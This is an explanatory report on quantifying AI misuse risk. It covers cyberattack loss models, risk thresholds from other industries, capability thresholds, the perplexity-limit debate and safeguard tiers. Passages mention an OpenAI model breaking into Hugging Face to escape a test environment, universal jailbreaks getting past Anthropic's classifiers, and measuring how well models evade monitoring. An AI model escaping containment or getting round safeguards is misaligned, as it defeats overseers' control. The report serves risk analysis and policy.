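A full probabilistic model breaks a scenario into parts, gives each part a range of values instead of a single figure, and combines them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project came mostly from SaferAI, and it calculates the yearly loss from each kind of attack by multiplying four quantities:

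Yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

One of the nine models is close to the scenario of criminals locking the records of dental practices and builders' merchants. It covers gangs of about ten people who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These gangs are more skilled than the fraudsters in the scenario, and their victims are larger, with 75 to 250 employees. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues give most likely values of 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, and a success rate of roughly 10%.

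These figures depend on a series of judgements. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with a rough total of 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of the right size, and that 40% of the gangs attacking such firms both locked and stole data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, and applying that share left around ten gangs. Three calculations put the number of attempts at 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200.

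They estimated the chance of success one step at a time, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step worked. Getting into the network has a most likely value of 60%, running malicious code 50%, and spreading to other machines 65%. Each of the nine uncertain steps up to locking the files has a value of at least 50%, but their product is only about 6%, near the rounded 10%. In a chain this long, modest improvements at several steps can help an attacker a great deal.

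The next table adapts these values to the dental-practice scenario. The central success rate comes from Murray and colleagues, as do the central values and ranges for groups and attempts. The other inputs, including every multiplier for the AI model's effect, are illustrative.

| Quantity | Without the AI model | Multiplier with the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 1.5 (1 to 2.25) |
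| Chance of success | 10% (5% to 20%) | 1.2 (1 to 1.44) |
| Loss per success | $50,000 ($15,000 to $150,000) | 1 (no change) |

The central values give a loss of $10 million a year without the AI model. With the model, 20 groups each make 300 attempts, 12% of which succeed, and the loss rises to $36 million. The number of groups increases by the largest factor, on the assumption that fraudsters who cannot program can now take part.

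Analysts work out the range using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each of the four quantities from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that each range covers 90% of the plausible values, that the quantities vary independently, and that each is as likely to be a given factor above the middle of its range as below it. Then 90% of the results are between about $0.5 million and $70 million without the AI model, and between about $1.5 million and $280 million with it. Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones would give a much wider range, from $56,000 to $600 million without the model, but all four quantities are very unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. The average without the model is about $18 million, well above the $10 million from the central values, because a few very bad combinations pull it up.

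The two ranges overlap heavily because most of the uncertainty concerns things that are the same in both cases, such as how many gangs there were to begin with. The ratio between the two losses has a much narrower range, from about 1.6 to 8.2, so the overlap doesn't mean that the AI model might easily make no difference.

A developer can make some decisions even with a range this wide. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and prevents half of the added loss is worth having almost anywhere in the range. If it costs $20 million a year, whether it is worth having depends on which end of the range is closer to the truth, so the developer needs better evidence before deciding.

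### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

The multipliers are the hardest numbers to find, because they depend on how much a model helps real criminals. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures only what the model can do in the test. Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements from specialists, to estimate real-world help from benchmark results.

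The researchers chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, taken from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked the experts to suppose that criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and everything easier. The experts were then asked to estimate how many gangs would be active and how often each step of an attack would succeed.

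Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing their peers'. A single scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only ransomware attacks on smaller firms.

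For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, in which criminals trick people with deceptive emails. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall, though, was an artefact, because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates and cut off the very bad outcomes that had raised the average.

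No single quantity explained the increases across the nine models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on these methods, describes the same pattern, in which attackers gain new abilities in some scenarios, work faster in others, and more people can carry out attacks in still others. A safeguard that works against one kind of attack may therefore do little against another.

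The researchers also modelled an AI that could solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks, and the estimated losses rose further. That case is probably the better guide to late 2026, now that OpenAI's Astra has met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions, with good reason. In the ransomware scenario, which both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as large. The results for the eight scenarios without a human panel may therefore understate the danger. The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without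 AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although phishing had the largest increase. The models also assume that criminals can get past an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their own protection. Murray and colleagues suggest also multiplying by the chance that a criminal gets unrestricted access to the AI. This would be especially useful to someone drafting a framework, because it would show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the loss.

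Panels of simulated experts are cheap enough to cover hundreds of scenarios, so the quality of their estimates matters. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate such panels rigorously rather than on using them immediately in a risk model. One concern is that language models agree with each other too much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers, and the researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models' estimates also rose with price, from 7% for a typical very cheap model to 13% for an expensive one. A panel in which one model plays every specialist will miss this variation between models.

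### Whether rare catastrophes can be scored

Analysts can check estimates of ransomware losses against police and insurance records, but they have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Critics of scoring argue that putting a number on a guess about such an event gives it more authority than it deserves. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of researchers' estimates of existential risk ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16%, so using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the result.

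A narrow margin of error can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval covers only uncertainty about the panel's average view, and that average could itself be far from the truth. They warn that their results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

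The multiplication method can also fail for new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium-processing plant. If no amateurs attempt this today, the starting values are zero, and multiplying them still gives zero. Someone then has to guess an absolute number without past data.

Supporters of scoring reply that a framework without numbers still depends on judgements about probability but leaves them unstated. A developer that adds safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold has in effect decided that the risk below the threshold is tolerable and that the safeguards reduce the risk above it enough. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can check either decision without an estimate of the risk. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger, for instance, require a plausible path to thousands of deaths but do not state how probable it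 must be, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-million chance could both qualify.

Publishing the numbers lets outsiders find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when a risk is only described as "moderate". For example, a police analyst who thinks far more than 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw can change that figure in Murray and colleagues' model and see how much the total changes.

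Supporters of numerical estimates have the better argument for harms like cybercrime, where some records exist and comparing two options matters more than the absolute level of risk. For rare catastrophes, a single percentage implies too much precision. A broad range with written reasons better reflects the uncertainty and still commits the assessor to an estimate that others can challenge. The drafter can then test whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. If either a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic would justify halting a model's release, the decision need not wait for experts to agree. If the decision would differ, more precise scoring is unlikely to help, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing the probability.

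## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation must not exceed. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety have set numerical thresholds for decades. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A developer can test for an ability without knowing how often it would lead to a disaster.

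### Numerical limits in other sectors

| Sector | Limit | Unit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, reactor | 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage | Per reactor per year | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| US nuclear power, people nearby | 0.1% of the risk of death they already face from other accidents, and likewise for cancer | Average risk per person | NRC, in 1986 |
| Airliners | About 1 in a billion for each catastrophic failure | Per flight hour | US and European aviation regulators |
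| British workplaces, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | Chance of death per person per year | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) |
| British workplaces, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in a million | Chance of death per person per year | HSE |

The NRC started from the risk to people who live near a plant. An average American had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal of a thousandth of that risk is about 1 in 2 million. Deaths after a nuclear accident depend on the containment building, the wind and how quickly people leave. This makes the risk hard to calculate for a particular plant, so the NRC uses the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down, as a stand-in. Analysts can estimate that frequency from the reliability of pumps, valves and power supplies, and a plant that keeps it below 1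 in 10,000 a year should also meet the goal for cancer deaths. Both figures are goals that guide the NRC's decisions, and missing one is not in itself illegal.

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the accident record. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. For new designs to do no worse, system failures could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

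The British limits create three bands. HSE regards a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and it rarely asks for more work on a risk below one in a million. In the wide band between them, an employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If the authorities value a life at £2 million, an employer could not refuse a £3 million safeguard that would save one life, but could refuse one that cost £200 million. A capability threshold has no middle band, so a developer whose model is just below it does not have to do anything extra, even if a cheap safeguard would remove much of the remaining risk.

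### Why other sectors can check their figures

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one per billion flight hours by waiting, since that is about 114,000 years in the air. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. Airlines then fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a serious mistake in the calculation shows up as accidents that investigators can trace to a cause.

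The nuclear record is thinner. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. At the American goal of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been at most about two. There have been at least five, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is crude, because the designs differ and a single tsunami caused three of the five, but it shows that the world's reactors as a group have not clearly met the goal.

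AI developers have almost no track record to compare with a risk limit. If n years pass without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only average rates above about one a year. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Pooling the experience of many models would help if the models were alike, but developers replace them within months with more capable ones. Unlike the causes of mechanical failure, people who misuse a model also change their methods when a safeguard blocks them.

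Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty with software, which does not wear out at a steady, measurable rate. They require more rigorous development and testing when an error would have worse consequences, instead of asking manufacturers for the probability that a flight-control program contains a fatal error. Capability thresholds follow the same reasoning by tying rules to something people can observe when they cannot measure the probability of harm.

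### Deriving a capability threshold

A stand-in measure is useful only if it is well linked to the harm it represents. Nuclear engineers have worked out how core damage could lead to deaths, but AI developers seldom publish a comparable link between a test result and a number of casualties. Campos and colleagues propose working back from a limit on harm, which would supply this link. The example below does this for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, using only illustrative numbers.

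| Step | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the total | Society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people | The risk threshold |
| 2. Divide it | Ten developers get equal shares | 1 in 10,000 per year for each |
| 3. Count attempts | Two groups a year attempt such an attack using this developer's model | The model may add 1 in 20,000 to each attempt's chance of success |
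| 4. Set the baseline | An attempt without the model succeeds once in 40,000 | The chance may rise to 3 in 40,000, three times the baseline |
| 5. Choose a test | In a trial, 10% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task without the model, and real attacks become more likely to succeed in the same proportion | The capability threshold is a 30% completion rate with the model |
| 6. Leave a margin | With the model, novices' completion rate in a trial may be up to a third lower than in real use | The developer acts when a trial shows 20% |

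The resulting rule is one a developer can apply, by strengthening the safeguards if a fifth of novices complete the task with the model's help. But the rule is very sensitive to the number of groups assumed in step 3. If eight groups a year used the model instead of two, the acceptable increase in each attempt's chance of success would be only 1 in 80,000. The threshold would fall to 15%, and the margin in step 6 would lower the point of action to 10%, a rate novices achieve without a model. If only one group used the model every four years, the threshold would be 170%, which no trial could reach. Intelligence agencies may have some idea which of these cases is closest to the truth, but a developer probably does not.

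Step 5 is even harder to defend. A laboratory task covers only one part of an attack, and the attackers must also obtain materials and avoid the police. A model that triples the success rate at the task might make no difference to the attack, or might remove the obstacle that stopped every earlier group. The derivation is still worth doing because it makes explicit the assumptions that a threshold such as "significant help to a novice" leaves hidden.

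### Tests that do not settle the question

Even a carefully derived threshold needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) reported, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

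Quick tests mostly measure knowledge, which an attacker needs but can't rely on alone. It is therefore reassuring when a model fails such a test, but one that passes could be anything from harmless to very dangerous. To learn more, Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

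A trial can fail to settle the matter. Suppose that 50 novices try the task in the example with the model and 50 without it, and that ten succeed with the model and five without. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24. The result is therefore consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that has passed the 30% threshold. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people, and recruiting them would delay the answer further.

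Anthropic resolved the doubt by introducing the safeguards in case its models had crossed the threshold. This was sensible while the safeguards were manageable. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that its uncertainty weakened the case. The company expects some safeguards at higher levels to be impossible without collective action, so taking the same precaution will become much harder. Drafters can prepare for this by specifying in advance whether stronger safeguards apply unless tests rule out a dangerous ability, or only once tests demonstrate it. Otherwise, the decision falls to whoever is under the most pressure to release the model.

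### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to test, because it depends on the pace of progress across a series of models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's two ways of meeting it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

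Anthropic clarified this definition in version 3.1 because readers could take the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which may not double the overall rate of progress. For example, if half of progress came from bigger computers and half from researchers' work, doubling the researchers' output would make overall progress only 50% faster.

During 2026 the evidence moved closer to the threshold without clearly reaching it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic judged, with less confidence than before, that it had not met the threshold. The company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the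 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's wider study put the acceleration at about twofold by October. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Because the range extends well above and below 2, the choice of method can decide whether a company has met the threshold.

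On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

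There is a good argument for acting on an expected doubling before it is proven. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will make its safety decision too late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had once recognized such an acceleration only afterwards.

However, outsiders lose most of their ability to check the decision. The filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts but could not publish them, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in this case by declaring a threshold met early.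 Another company could use the same wording to declare that it expected no doubling, and the public would be no better able to test that claim. An expectation-based threshold therefore needs an independent reviewer who can see the forecasts and publish a verdict on them.

A threshold also needs to have a consequence when it is met. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, which suggests that the declaration did not automatically stop or slow anything.

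Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find another way to disregard the crossing. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. Some rewording is unavoidable because the science is so young, and the clarification in version 3.1 was an improvement. A change is much more suspect when it comes after the test results and relaxes the requirement.

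### The argument over marginal risk

Developers also disagree about what they should measure a model's risk against. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to existing risks, including those from competitors' models. If a criminal can already download an equally capable rival model that has no safeguards, withholding a second model would prevent very little crime, and its developer would lose customers and perhaps its influence over how the industry behaves.

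OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can move others towards safer practices, because those practices attract recruits and customers, and rivals copy what works. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and he now wants the law to limit how fast AI improves itself.

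Comparing each model to the current market is a problem because the market keeps changing. Suppose that existing tools give an attacker a 1% chance of success, and that every developer promises not to raise this by more than a fifth. The first release raises the chance to 1.2%. Competitors match it, and 1.2% becomes the baseline for the next release. After ten such rounds the chance is 6.2%, although every developer has kept its promise.

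Assessing only marginal risk can also leave a danger entirely uncounted. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models. Removing any one model wouldn't reduce the danger, because attackers could use the other four, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the five models together create all of the danger.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 in OpenAI's "net new" test, prevents the first of these problems. The NRC's goal for people near a reactor is also marginal, since it compares the plant's risk with the other risks they face. But those other risks come from everyday life, such as car accidents and falls, so a careless reactor operator elsewhere cannot raise them enough to allow more nuclear risk.

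Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when describing the stricter set. Its risk reports are supposed to address the gap between the two. This is more honest than quietly lowering the standard, and it preserves an absolute level of safety as a reference point. But it does not limit the risk, because the company can report a large gap and carry on.

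A company can reasonably consider what its competitors will do when judging what it can achieve alone, but their behavior is a poor basis for deciding how much risk the public should bear. A developer that relies on marginal risk should also report the absolute risk, use a baseline with a fixed date, and state how far it would follow a reckless competitor in accepting more risk.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

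The obvious solution to the competitive problem is a limit that all developers share. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed such a limit based on a statistic called perplexity.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token, or piece of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as the developer wants. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

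OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that progress in prediction is the key thing to track, because most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

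Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Under their proposal, limits on how far AI may surpass people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not give a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

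Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model. Some of the scores Kaplan cites appear in a Chinese news report on his reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

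OpenAI's own history supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict much more now.

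In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate the gap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

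Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards reinforcement learning. He regards that shift as dangerous because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

His remaining objection is that a company could, with almost no effort, make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might find it much harder to judge an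 unusual choice of training data or a new way of dividing text into tokens. Ordinary differences between companies' tokens already make their scores hard to compare, although Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

They also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, and that a company could use them all at once if the limit loosened or the company decided to cheat. Assuming a reasonable third party judges compliance, the three still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time and an imperfect standard can be improved. They also think it plausible that further training could already turn current pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on perplexity would come too late to prevent the most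 worrying development.

A perplexity limit is an absolute number, so a competitor's release does not change what it permits. But nobody has shown how perplexity corresponds to the chance of harm, and Pachocki himself lists its distance from practical safety tests among its weaknesses. If the first limit is to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Altman and Brockman want, developers should measure that directly. Kaplan proposes tracking how well models evade monitoring, along with their overall capability after training and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on those measures would be harder to agree on than a single number, but much more closely tied to the dangers it is meant to prevent.

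## Matching safeguards to levels of danger

A threshold is useful only if someone must act when a model crosses it. Frameworks therefore define tiers of danger and require specific safeguards for each. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out such if-then commitments in 2023, including readiness to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Most company frameworks have roughly this structure, but they differ widely on pausing.

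### The parts of a tier

A complete tier has a trigger, a set of safeguards, evidence that the safeguards work, and a consequence if they are missing. At the swimming pool, the trigger might be a thirtieth child in the water and the safeguard a second lifeguard. The evidence would be a recent rescue drill, since a name on the rota doesn't prove that the person can reach a drowning child in time. The consequence would be closing the deep end if the second lifeguard is ill. Without that rule, the manager would have to decide what to do while customers are waiting to get in.

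Drafters can describe the safeguards as a list of controls or as a result to achieve. Anyone can check a list, but it goes out of date as attackers learn. A required result, such as "a criminal gang cannot steal the model", lasts longer but needs somebody to judge whether the developer has achieved it. RAND, an American research organisation, took the results approach in 2024 when it defined five security levels for model weights by the attacker each should defeat:

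| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Several developers now use these levels as a common scale for security. No such scale exists for the safeguards on a model's use, so comparing two companies' filters is much harder.

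### The laboratory model

Anthropic based its original tiers loosely on biosafety levels, the system that laboratories use to match precautions to dangerous microbes.

| Biosafety level | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | An open bench, lab coats, handwashing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could create a spray |
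| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply or fully enclosed cabinets, in an isolated area |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. American guidance allows a hospital to test blood containing HIV at level 2, but recommends level 3 for growing the virus in large volumes. AI frameworks can borrow this idea, because a model answering questions in a chat window needs different precautions from the same model running unattended on a company's servers.

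Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

The analogy with biosafety levels fails in part because an AI developer creates something new and then finds out how dangerous it is, possibly before anyone has designed the safeguards it needs. A biology laboratory knows which microbe it has ordered, and level 4 laboratories, which are built for the most dangerous microbes, have existed for decades.

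Laboratories also never intend to release Ebola, whereas AI developers want millions of people to use their models, so most of the safeguards have to work while the public is using the model. AI models can also find and exploit flaws in their containment, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did to get out of a test environment. Biosafety manuals don't have to anticipate this. An American laboratory that wants to work with Ebola must register with the federal government and accept inspections, while AI developers mostly assign their own levels and inspect themselves.

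### Four current designs

The next table compares three companies' tiers with those in a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds, with no overall ranking | High and Critical, in each of three categories | Critical capability levels in each domain | Green, yellow and red zones for each risk |
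| What follows | A company plan, beside a stricter recommendation for the industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards on use, and security matched to a RAND level | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspension |
| If safeguards are missing | No automatic pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High; no further development at Critical | No release until the company's governance body accepts the safety argument | Development or deployment stops |

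OpenAI's framework separates its levels most clearly. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it applies the same test during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. How strict these rules are depends on what "sufficiently" means, and the leaders who decide that also decide when the product goes on sale.

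Google DeepMind identifies how a model could cause severe harm in a domain and sets a critical capability level at the minimum ability the model would need to do so. It recommends security of about SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, rising to about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a condition about competitors: it wrote that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

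The Chinese framework uses a yellow line to warn that a model is approaching danger and a red line to prohibit risks that nobody should accept. To place a model, assessors consider what it can do, the setting in which people use it, and who might misuse it. When the Shanghai laboratory tested recent models in July 2025, it found none in a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them on biological and chemical risks. The yellow zone is a good idea because a developer with only one line tends to discover that it needs new safeguards just when it wants to release the model.

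### Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. The protections are still the most developed example of a safeguard tier in use.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. These protections include *classifiers*, which are separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous content; exemptions for trusted users; continual searches for ways around the safeguards; and security controls.

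In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described how the layers were meant to work together. If someone disguised a request for help with a toxin as research for a novel, the system would first check the type of account, since a vetted vaccine laboratory may have permission to discuss things that the public may not. One classifier would screen the request while another scored the answer as the model produced it, so that the system could stop the answer mid-sentence. Afterwards, a small model would scan the conversation and refer anything suspicious to a more capable one. If the disguise had worked, staff would block that technique and retrain the classifiers on it. People would also review the hard cases.

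The classifiers are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on almost any question. A single forbidden fact is rarely enough to make a weapon, but someone with a reliable jailbreak could use the model at every stage of a long project. In Anthropic's early 2025 tests of a prototype, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge that February, one participant still found a universal jailbreak within days.

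Anthropic now promises classifiers "at least as robust" as that first generation. Most frameworks offer less than this checkable minimum, but attackers have had well over a year to practise since then. The company acknowledges that it "cannot make guarantees" against people who keep adapting.

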